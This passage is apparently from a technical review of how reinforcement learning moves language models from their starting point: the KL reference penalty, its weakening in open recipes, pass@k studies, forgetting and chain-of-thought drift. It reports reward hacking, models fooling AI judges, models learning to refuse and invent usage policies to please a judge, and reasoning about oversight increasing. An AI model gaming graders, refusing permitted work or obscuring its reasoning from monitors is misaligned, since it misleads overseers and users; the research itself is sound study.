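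A developer can also spend the extra money on more attempts at the same tasks with the same grader, in which case the worried argument applies in full. Ord estimates that ten times as much RL adds about 15 points to a benchmark score in the middle of its range. But with ten times as many rollouts, a rare exploit turns up ten times as often on average. A behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would occur about 0.75 times, on average, in a run the size of Pro's, and about 7.5 times in a run ten times as large.

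## What has happened to the reference penalty

Since early 2025, many developers of open models have dropped the reference penalty, cut it to a nominal size or updated the reference model during training. Others still use the penalty, often only in some training stages. So the claim that fewer terms now tie a model to its starting point is largely right for open models. But the change probably removed less protection than it might seem, because the penalty weights (β) in recent recipes are too small to outweigh the reward from a successful exploit.

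### Why developers added the penalty

The penalty became common with RLHF because reward models are unreliable on text unlike their training data. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes limiting the harm from reward errors as the penalty's main purpose. It cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that true performance starts to fall when the KL divergence grows too large during training with a flawed reward. Some early developers adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen target.

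The same 2023 work also gave developers a reason to doubt the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Both findings can be true. If a model gets worse after moving a certain distance, either a penalty or ending the run early can stop it from going that far.

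### Why recipes for verifiable rewards dropped it

DAPO, an open recipe for RL on reasoning problems, appeared in March 2025 without the penalty, and others followed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) summarizes the argument that the penalty is unnecessarily conservative for long reasoning. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives a similar account. Models naturally diverge from their starting point as they learn to reason at length, so a penalty on divergence works against the purpose of the training.

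Length matters because the exact objective sums KL over the tokens of a response. Suppose the policy's KL divergence from the reference model averages 0.05 per token. The total is then 10 for a 200-token answer and 1,000 for a 20,000-token answer. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.01 for the short answer and 1 for the long one, which is as large as the reward for a correct answer.

Verifiable rewards also weaken the original reason for the penalty, because a program that compares a final answer with the known one works equally well even if the reasoning before it is odd. Ackermann and colleagues note that developers abandoned the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, and they warn that omitting it when training against reward models or AI judges risks reward hacking.

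The penalty also takes computing power, because the frozen copy has to process every rollout. By the counts used above for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, RL uses eight operations per active parameter for each token, and the frozen copy would add two more.

Another problem is how training software estimates the divergence. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the common estimator can give a very large weight to a token that the current model finds much less likely than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model gives a token a 10% chance and the current model gives it 0.01%. If the current model produces that token, the common estimator pushes its probability back up with a weight of 999. DeepSeek's corrected version uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the weight is about 7. DeepSeek found that the common estimator's noisy updates could degrade the model's output and make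 training unstable. The penalty's poor reputation may therefore be partly due to how developers implemented it.

### What published recipes use

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) is the broadest survey. It covers the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026. Pan found that four of the models were trained without the KL term. The other nine may not all have kept it, because some reports include little detail about methods. Pan also examined seven open-source programs for RL training. All seven let users set β to zero, and TRL does so by default.

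DeepSeek kept the penalty in V3.2's objective but found that its best strength differs by domain. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none can give better results.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. Amazon used no reference penalty in the reasoning stage. It began the coding stage without one, then added a penalty with a coefficient (β) of 0.000001 as a "stability guard" when it doubled the maximum response length. In the search stage, where an AI judge scores the answers, it used a coefficient of 0.001.

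| Model | Date | β | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | March 2025 | 0 | Long reasoning |
| NVIDIA Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 2025 | 0.0001, with resets | Mathematics, code, science, puzzles, instructions |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 0 | Tasks with rule-based rewards |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 0 | Tasks with rule-based rewards |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Varies by domain | Weak or zero in mathematics |
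| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | 0 | Reasoning |
| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | 0, then 0.000001 | Competitive programming |
| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | 0.001 | Web search |
| MiMo-V2.6 | September 2026 | 0 | Mostly programming |

Kimi K2 does not fit neatly into the table. Pan reports that Moonshot AI trained it with the objective used for an earlier model, Kimi k1.5. That objective penalizes divergence from a recent version of the policy, so it does not keep the model close to its state before RL.

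The table leaves out the leading American companies because they do not publish this information for their flagship models. According to Pan, OpenAI's report on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, also omits it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may use strong penalties, weak ones or none.

Chang and colleagues on the Rufus-Air team used another way to limit reward hacking. They ordered the training stages mainly by how easily a model could game the reward, starting with mathematics and programming and ending with training against a learned reward model. This order shortened the time the model spent under the least reliable reward.

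### Keeping the penalty but moving the reference

NVIDIA made the best-known case for keeping the penalty. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours and found that even a β of 0.0001 helped keep training stable. Without enough restraint, the model settled too early on a narrow range of responses and stopped exploring. NVIDIA suggested that the case for dropping the penalty often applies to base models without fine-tuning. Its own run started from a model that could already reason at length, so it had more to preserve.

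But NVIDIA also found that the penalty could eventually dominate training and leave the model almost unable to improve. So when progress stalled or test scores fell, it replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. One such reset restored programming scores after a sharp drop.

NVIDIA used the common estimator that DeepSeek later corrected, which may explain how the penalty could dominate with a β of only 0.0001. A token that is 100,000 times as likely under the reference model as under the current model would add about 100,000 to the estimate, or 10 after multiplying by β.

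The exact solution from the first section shows what resets do to the distance a model can travel. A fully optimized round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. If the result becomes the new reference model, the next round multiplies by the same exponential again. After m rounds the policy is

pₘ(y) = p₀(y) × exp(m × r(y)/β) / Zₘ

where p₀ is the original model and Zₘ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the solution for a single round with β/m, so five fully optimized rounds at β = 0.25 end in the same place as one round at β = 0.05. In the three-option programming example, the rounds go as follows:

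| Round | Exploit's share | KL from the round's own reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 68% | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.19 | 6.2 |

A developer who tracked only the divergence that training penalizes would never see it exceed 0.42. It falls in the last round because the exploit is already common in the new reference model. Over the same rounds, the exploit's share rises from 0.1% to 93%. The first section gave a limit on divergence, the gain in reward divided by β. After m rounds, that limit is m times as large. If the number of resets is unlimited, no penalty, however strong, limits the total distance.

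Real training rounds stop short of the exact solution. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, state the same β/m rule and test it on a model with 9 billion parameters. They trained the model to choose the next safety test to run and, separately, the next step in checking a physics problem. They ran eight rounds for each task and replaced the reference model after each round. The measured changes followed the predicted pattern fairly well, but the effective β was about three times the ideal value, so eight rounds moved the model about as far as two or three fully optimized rounds would have. At that rate, the exploit in the example would need about 15 rounds to reach 93%.

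The rule matters most when β is fairly large. At NVIDIA's β of 0.0001, even one round, if fully optimized, would put nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, so how far the model moved from its starting point depended mainly on how long NVIDIA trained it.

Training in stages can have the same effect as resetting the reference. Rufus-Air's search stage penalizes divergence from the model that entered that stage, and that model had already gone through five stages of RL. Any behavior the model learned in those stages became part of the new reference.

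However, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets in RLHF led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. In their account, reward errors often form narrow peaks, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot, and training with resets tends to settle in flatter regions. How far a model has moved is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it is exploiting its reward.

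### How much protection a small penalty gives

Suppose an exploit scores half a point higher than ordinary behavior and has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model. If the trained model always uses the exploit, the penalty is about 13.8 × β, which outweighs the gain only if β is above about 0.036. The positive values of β in the table are between 36 and 36,000 times smaller than that.

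At β = 0.001, the penalty would reduce the reward by less than 0.03 even for an exploit with a one-in-a-trillion chance. A run is very unlikely to find such an exploit at all, so in these recipes rare behavior stays rare far more because it is hard to find than because of the penalty.

The usual form of GRPO weakens the penalty further, because it divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group. If one of 16 attempts passes, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so dividing by it makes the gap between success and failure about four times as large. This has the same effect as cutting β to a quarter. Chang and colleagues left out this division in the search stage, partly because it can make a small error by the judge count as much as a real success. Their β of 0.001 therefore applied to the reward on its original scale.

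A small penalty can still affect a run that stops before reaching the exact solution. In the search stage, Chang and colleagues found that entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty and only to 0.94 with it. The smaller rise is evidence of steadier training, but they did not measure whether the penalty reduced cheating.

Pass-or-fail rewards also weaken the case for the penalty. Dymetman shows that the exact solution keeps correct answers and passing exploits in their original ratio at every β above zero, as in the earlier pass-or-fail example. A smaller β makes the model pass more often without changing the mix of passing attempts.

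At β = 0, the objective no longer gives a higher score for keeping the original mix of answers. A varied set of correct answers, a single correct answer repeated every time and an exploit that always passes all score the same. RL tends to stay near its starting point, which may still help preserve variety. In theory, a tiny β restores the original mix's advantage, but Dymetman argues that this often fails in practice because a real network cannot match the ideal distribution exactly. As β falls, training then puts more weight on avoiding the last few failures than on preserving variety, and the model can collapse onto a few safe answers.

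### When reward errors have heavy tails

The penalty can also fail with a learned reward, even if β is large enough to keep the divergence tiny. Kwa and colleagues split the reward into true usefulness plus an error and asked how often extreme errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, whereas in a light-tailed one, such as the bell curve, it falls very quickly. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. When the errors cause the heavy tail, such a policy may be no more useful than the starting model.

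For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². A policy that produces an error above 1,000 in 1% of its responses gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a divergence of only about 0.08. A policy that produces an error above a million once in 100,000 responses gains just as much, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. The penalty depends on how often the policy does something unusual and how unlikely that was, while the reward also depends on how large the error is. Very rare, very large errors can therefore add a lot of reward while adding little to the penalty.

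If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, the optimal policy becomes more and more useful as β falls.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails. They also used a search algorithm to look for text that one of the models would score very highly. The highest-scoring text they found had only a modest score and was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would produce a divergence of about 13. They found no sign that this failure affected the models they tested, but they warn that future rewards could have heavier tails. They also doubt that errors are independent of usefulness in practice.

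The theorem doesn't apply to a reward between 0 and 1, since no error can exceed one point. Pass-or-fail checks are therefore safe from this failure, though an exploit that passes can still come to dominate the model's outputs. The reward models used in RLHF usually have no fixed maximum score, so this failure could occur in the setting where developers most wanted the penalty's protection.

### Experiments that vary the penalty

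Few studies have changed β and measured the effect on reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to score well with a small AI judge. They measured real quality with a much stronger judge, which had supplied the small one's training data. When the small judge scored answers without reasoning first, its scores kept rising while the stronger judge's scores began to fall. Liu and colleagues left out the reference penalty by default because they had not found that it improved performance.

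Developers first adopted the penalty for learned rewards like this one, so its failure to help is significant, though performance is a less direct measure than the amount of hacking. A penalty might not help because the reward for a hack can outweigh it. GRPO measures rewards in standard deviations, so at β = 0.1, a hack that scores three standard deviations above the average outweighs the penalty for a divergence of up to 30. That is enough to make a response common even if it started with a probability of one in ten trillion. A much stronger penalty could prevent this, but it would also limit what the models could learn.

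Small judges that reasoned before scoring produced models that the stronger judge also rated highly. But the highest-scoring models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declare the refusal appropriate. The stronger judge gave these responses high scores too, so its scores were not a reliable measure of quality here.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tests the penalty in simulated environments whose rules contain loopholes. Tying the policy to a reference model changed its behavior only marginally. As long as a loophole still offered reward, the policy kept adapting toward it.

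*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether any strength of penalty could work. It compares three policies in small grid-based games: a safe starting policy, one that exploits the reward and one that plays as intended. The penalty measures divergence in the situations a policy reaches, which some researchers prefer to comparing individual actions. A useful penalty must rank the intended policy above the other two. In two of the four games, no penalty weight achieved this in any of the ten runs when KL was the measure. A weight strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the intended policy. These policies are far simpler than language models, but the problem is the same as in the earlier example, where the penalty kept the new, better solution as rare as the unforeseen exploit.

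A reference penalty can preserve cheating that training would otherwise remove. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. The model was small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible response.

Before RL, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different wrong answer that the checker accepted, RL without a penalty reduced this to 2.5%. The same network handles all the problems, so whenever the checker rejected a wrong answer on one problem, the model became less likely to give that answer on the others. A fully optimized penalty would have kept the share at about 13%, because, as Li and colleagues point out, the exact solution for any β above zero has the same share of wrong answers among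 accepted ones as the starting model.

The sharing worked in the opposite direction when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer. At the learning rate that Li and colleagues selected, the share of wrong answers ended at 16% on average, with the ten runs ranging from 2% to 56%. At three times that learning rate, the share rose by about 60 percentage points. In that case, returning to the starting mix would have been an improvement. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on whether RL would otherwise make a given kind of cheating more or less common. A shortcut that works across many tasks is more worrying, and it resembles the general habit of pleasing graders that concerns Greenblatt.

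Ackermann and colleagues tested gradient regularization, which penalizes the size of the gradient instead of distance from a reference model. This steers training away from the narrow peaks where they expect reward errors. In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters learned to fool an AI judge on school mathematics problems even though the judge could see the correct answers. The gradient grew sharply as the model began to fool the judge, and penalizing the gradient's size kept true performance from collapsing. Across their experiments, the method did better than a KL penalty. Their theory covers only errors that form sharp peaks, so a model could still come to rely on a shortcut that the grader rewards consistently across many similar responses.

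## How far reinforcement learning moves a model

Many recipes use a weak reference penalty or none, so how close a model stays to its starting point depends mainly on the other restraints, such as RL's use of the model's own samples. Researchers have tested those restraints by comparing models before and after RL. Most of the experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the results depend heavily on what was measured.

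### Giving the base model more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, tested mostly on mathematics. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

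With enough tries, a model can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25.

The crossing of the curves suggests that RL selects among things the base model can already do. Take two problems, one of which gets easier during RL while the other gets harder:

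| | Problem A | Problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 80% | 0.01% | 40% | 51% |

RL made the model far more reliable on a typical attempt, but it also nearly eliminated a solution that the base model occasionally found. After RL, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero, and the model solved almost no competition problems that the base model couldn't. In a separate run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

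This is good evidence that RL in mathematics selects from solutions the base model can already find, but it doesn't show that the trained model stays close to the base model, because RL can turn a rare solution into the usual one. Pass@k also counts exploits only when they produce a correct answer.

Yue and colleagues also tried adding a reference penalty with a β of 0.001. The single-attempt score hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. This is only one run with one value of β, but it shows that a penalty for moving away from the base model can fail to preserve the range of problems the base model could solve.

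### Where RL adds abilities

Other researchers found that RL-trained models stayed ahead of base models even when both had many attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two results. In its controlled experiments, RL improved pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Mathematics and programming make up a large part of ordinary pretraining data, so base models can already produce most of the solutions that RL could find.

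Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) later found both patterns with a single training method in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. They ran RL without a reference penalty on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Pass@64 fell below the base model's on mathematics and programming but rose on logic puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. One 3-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate on these puzzles rose from 6.5% to 93%.

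Some reports of new abilities rely on too few attempts to bear on the dispute. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds that RL keeps a wide lead in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but it allows at most 16 attempts, and Yue's curves often cross at higher numbers of attempts.

An agent that can search for information may need several searches in one attempt. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of attempts, up to 64, and the number of search rounds allowed in each, up to five. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, with a reference penalty, and tested it on three sets of 100 problems. The hardest search questions were "bridge" questions, where the model has to find one fact before it can look up another, such as a film's director and then the director's nationality.

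| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Before RL | After RL | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the original model scored slightly higher on a single attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5% for the RL-trained model. The RL-trained model overtook it at about four attempts, and its lead kept growing with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent can do.

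The result is interesting, but it rests on few questions. In the mathematics row, three gains and three losses left the total unchanged. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. The two kinds of search question together show ten gains and two losses, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. So RL probably did help, but it helped as much on the independent searches as on the bridge questions, which counts against the claim that the gain is specific to tasks where one search depends on another.

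A model's abilities can also appear to have "expanded" to questions that the original model could already solve, but only rarely. If RL raises a question's success rate from 0.5% to 5%, the chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts rises from 27% to 96%. Zhai and colleagues found that neither model benefited from more than two rounds, and that the RL-trained model's reasoning about what it had found was less probable under the original model than its search queries were. They similarly conclude that RL shifted probability toward existing strategies that more often led to correct answers, without adding many new ones.

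### What happens to individual chess moves

Pass@k reveals whether a model ever succeeds, but not how its other behavior changes. Chess allows a closer look because every position has a short list of legal moves. Shen and colleagues, whose chess experiments also produced the scaling law described earlier, compared the probability of each move before and after RL in a model with 50 million parameters. They averaged over 128 samples of the model's reasoning for each puzzle and sorted the changes into types. Three matter most here:

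- The correct move was already among the model's top three and became more likely.
- The correct move had a probability below 5% and rose into the top three.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three, while the model's favorite wrong move became more likely.

The first change was the most common on easy puzzles, while the second and third became more frequent on harder ones. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. RL then made the correct move the most likely, though a different wrong move also kept a large share.

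Pure sharpening would look different. It raises every probability to the same power α and rescales:

p_after(move) ∝ p_before(move)^α

An α above 1 makes likely moves more likely and unlikely moves less likely, without changing their order. Suppose a wrong move has a probability of 60% and the correct one 4%, a ratio of 15 to 1. At α = 1.35, the best fit that Shen and colleagues found after 750 steps of RL, the ratio would grow to about 39 to 1. Sharpening therefore can't raise a correct move from the bottom of the list to the top. Overall, the best fit accounted for only 17% of the difference between the model before and after RL. For the middle half of positions, the figure ranged from 8% to 93%, so sharpening describes some positions well and others hardly at all.

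Training sometimes made the model more likely to play a wrong move, so the changes don't look like a free search for the best move either. A global maximizer would play the correct move in every puzzle, however unlikely that move had been at the start. The test puzzles were not in the training data, so all these changes come from habits the model learned on other puzzles. A habit that solves many training puzzles can lead to the wrong move in a new position. And because training rewarded only complete solutions, a good first move on a hard puzzle often earned no reward.

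Shen and colleagues use this mixture to explain why RL raised the single-attempt score while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in their larger models. The newly found correct moves helped, but the strengthened wrong moves offset that gain.

The 5% threshold is fairly high. A typical position in the middle of a game has about 30 legal moves, so a player choosing at random would pick each one about 3% of the time. Many of the moves that RL "discovered" were only uncommon, so the model would have tried them often enough in training to learn from them. The chess results are evidence that RL can reverse a model's preferences, but they don't show it finding extremely rare behavior.

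### Whether the model's own samples keep change small

The theorem in *RL's Razor* implies that RL tends toward the nearest policy that always succeeds, even without a reference penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested how much real models change without that penalty. They trained dozens of versions, with different settings, of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and of a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. As RL improved the language model's score on a new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed almost the same. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores substantially, especially when the training task was mathematics.

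The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues then gave the classifier supervised training on the set of correct labels closest to its original behavior, and it forgot even less than it did under RL. This suggests that a model forgets less when training leads it to a solution close to its original behavior, as RL usually does and other methods can.

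How near the target can be depends on how often the starting model succeeds. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives the policy closest to the starting model for any chosen success rate. If the starting model succeeds with probability z and training raises that to s, the KL divergence from the starting model must be at least

s × log(s/z) + (1 − s) × log((1 − s)/(1 − z))

The minimum divergence required to raise success from 50% to 80% is 0.19. Starting from 5%, it is 1.9, and from 0.1%, it is 5.0. Even if RL moves a model no farther than necessary, it must move the model far when success was rare at the start. The same work shows that learning from one's own samples doesn't guarantee the minimum divergence. On-policy self-distillation, which trains a model on its own samples against token-by-token targets from a version of itself, can move the model farther.

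Other tests also suggest that training on the model's own samples is less decisive in preventing forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) separated the source of the samples from the other choices in distillation, and found that the learning rate was the strongest predictor of forgetting. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a small RL run and a harsh round of fine-tuning moved a model by almost exactly the same amount on one measure of distance. The model kept 83% of its earlier performance after fine-tuning and almost all of it after RL, which is evidence against the idea that distance alone determines forgetting. However, the RL run raised the target score only from 44.8% to 47.2%, so little else in the model needed to change.

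The agents that Zhai and colleagues trained fit the more favorable picture. The model used about 40 different search sequences in 64 attempts at a bridge question before RL, and about 46 after. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions cut this to 15 and reduced the bridge questions the model could solve from 77 to 73. But the RL run included a penalty, so we can't conclude that sampling alone preserved the variety.

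Forgetting has a further problem as a test of optimization pressure, because a model can keep its old skills and still learn to cheat. The measure that best predicted forgetting was the forward KL divergence, which averages over the original model's responses. Suppose an exploit becomes a hundred times as common, going from 0.1% of responses to 10%, and all other responses shrink in proportion. Forward KL is then only 0.10, because the original model rarely used the exploit. The reverse KL in the usual reference penalty is 0.37, which doesn't look alarming either.

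Reverse KL has a different limitation. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that a model can settle on a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference model already used them. A model that always gives a response the reference model gave 10% of the time has a reverse KL of only 2.3, even though it never gives any other response.

### Losing ground during a single run

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for damage to unrelated skills, but Shen, Milani and colleagues found much more damage on the kind of problem the model was practicing. They tracked each test problem's success rate through training and compared its peak with its final level. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, success rates peaked an average of 28.2 percentage points above their starting levels, but the model had lost 17.5 of those points by the end of the run.

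During reinforcement learning (RL), a model can forget solutions even though nobody changes the training data, which is called endogenous forgetting. As the model changes, so do its attempts and the set of problems that yield a useful signal. If it stops finding a solution altogether, RL can't bring that solution back. On a set of letter-and-digit puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving within 150 steps for roughly this reason.

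To separate this effect from the rest of RL, they saved the successful attempts from RL runs and used them for ordinary supervised training. They trained one copy of the model on these attempts in their original order and another on the same attempts in random order. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. A Llama model trained on programming lost 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with random order.

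Replay, which mixes the model's earlier successes into training, was the most effective remedy. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it cut the loss from 17.5 points to 4.5 and raised the final score from 34.4% to 41.3%. A reference penalty helped less. It preserved most of the base model's range in programming, where that range was already wide, but it can't protect what a model learns later because it holds the model to what it could do before RL. In mathematics, plain RL collapsed at high learning rates, and adding the penalty didn't reliably prevent this.

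Drift can also be mistaken for successful training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to failed RL runs, describes runs in which training reward and KL from the reference model both rise steadily while scores on held-out problems fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It attributes this to reward exploitation and recommends a KL penalty coefficient (β) of at least 0.001. A penalty this small can do more to limit this kind of drift, which accumulates over thousands of tokens, than to prevent a single decision to cheat. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) also includes a penalty for moving away from the base model in its remedy for drift in agents. It attributes that drift partly to taking many updates from a small pool of tasks.

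Developers measure KL on the prompts they are training on, so a low value is limited evidence about how the model behaves on other prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a penalty on the current task protects behavior on earlier tasks only if the two sets of data are similar enough. A model could stay close to its reference on programming problems and still change how it answers medical questions.

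### Small changes in the weights

Another way to measure distance is to compare the weights, the numbers that make up the network. *The Path Not Taken* examined published models and found that RL left 36% to 92% of the stored weights exactly as they were, while supervised fine-tuning left only 0.6% to 18.8%. The models that RL changed most had been through NVIDIA's long training runs. Among five RL-trained models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA's two kept 36% and 38% of their weights unchanged, and the other three kept 46% to 54%.

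These figures understate how much RL changes a model's weights. The usual number format stores so few digits that rounding can erase a change much smaller than half a percent of a weight's value. When the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged did change. When Shenfeld and colleagues stored the weights more precisely, they found that all of them changed. The extra precision didn't affect the model's performance.

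A small change in weights can also produce a large change in behavior. If every token of a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely. The 13-number update that Morris and colleagues trained is another example. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image classifier, measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and small changes sometimes did harm when large ones did not.

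### Drift in the language of reasoning

The clearest signs of movement in large models are in their written reasoning. A reward that checks only the final answer gives the same score to any reasoning that reaches it, so it does nothing to keep the wording ordinary. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that RL with verifiable rewards allows this language to drift without limit, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In the paper's experiments, the drift appeared on tasks where training couldn't simply draw the required behavior out of the base model.

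They also prove that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. DeepSeek saw a mild version of this trade-off with R1. It added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language and reported a slight loss of performance.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 reasoning models. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." One suggestion in *The unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a LessWrong discussion, is that o3's wording was drift, since repeating a word is an inefficient way to think and nothing rewarded o3 for writing like a person. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that some other stage of training caused it.

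Reinforcement learning can change the content of a model's reasoning as well as its wording. OpenAI reports that reasoning about how a task is scored or overseen increased in both games and evaluations.

Claude models' reasoning was notably easier to read in the 14-model comparison. This could mean that RL changed them less, but developers can also make reasoning readable by training on it. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to the system that graded it. Readable reasoning in a model trained this way is weak evidence that RL doesn't change style.

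Odd wording is a poor measure of bad behavior, because a model could reason in a mixture of languages and solve the task honestly, or plan an exploit in perfect English. But the drift does show that outcome-based RL has moved large models' reasoning far from the way people write. This counts against the persona selection model's tentative prediction that reasoning should stay readable. It also makes other changes harder to notice, since developers rely on reading the reasoning to catch cheating.

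### From small models to large ones

None of these experiments measured KL divergence from the pretrained model through a full training run at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether their law holds at that scale, and Shen, Milani and colleagues leave open whether endogenous forgetting occurs there.

RL could move a larger model less, because a larger model succeeds more often before RL begins and so needs less divergence to reach a given success rate under the shortest-route formula. For tasks that pretraining covered well, such as routine mathematics, the small-model finding that RL mostly selects among behaviors the model already has is probably a fair guide to larger models.

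But developers don't spend most of a large RL budget on tasks the model can already do. Xiaomi, for instance, discarded groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, which concentrates training on problems at the edge of the model's ability. The controlled experiments found new abilities on problems of this kind. Sullivan and Koller found that tasks beyond the base model's abilities lead to language drift. As a model improves, its developer needs harder problems, so the starting success rate on those problems may stay low however large the model gets.

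A typical small experiment is also shorter than a large run, with one round of RL on one kind of task, whereas a current model may go through several rounds on many kinds. Even if each round moves the model no further than it needs to, the total movement can be large. The small-model experiments therefore seem more likely to understate than to exaggerate how far RL moves leading models.

There is only weak evidence about the effect of model size alone. On mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model that Shen, Milani and colleagues trained fell 17.5 points from its best results, while two 3-billion-parameter models fell 9.6 and 7.7. The larger model had also gained more and came from a newer family, so the comparison can't isolate size, but it gives some reason to doubt that size alone keeps a model stable.

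## Longer tasks and more autonomy

Most of the experiments on how much RL changes a model used problems that need one answer or a few searches. Leading models also work as agents on tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, and one task can involve hundreds or thousands of actions. During training, a single score at the end may have to cover all of those actions. During deployment, a longer task gives the agent more chances to do something unusual, even if the model never changes.

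### How long the tasks are

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks where the model should succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them. It runs each model six times on each task, fits a curve relating success to the time humans take, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

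| Model | METR's result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |

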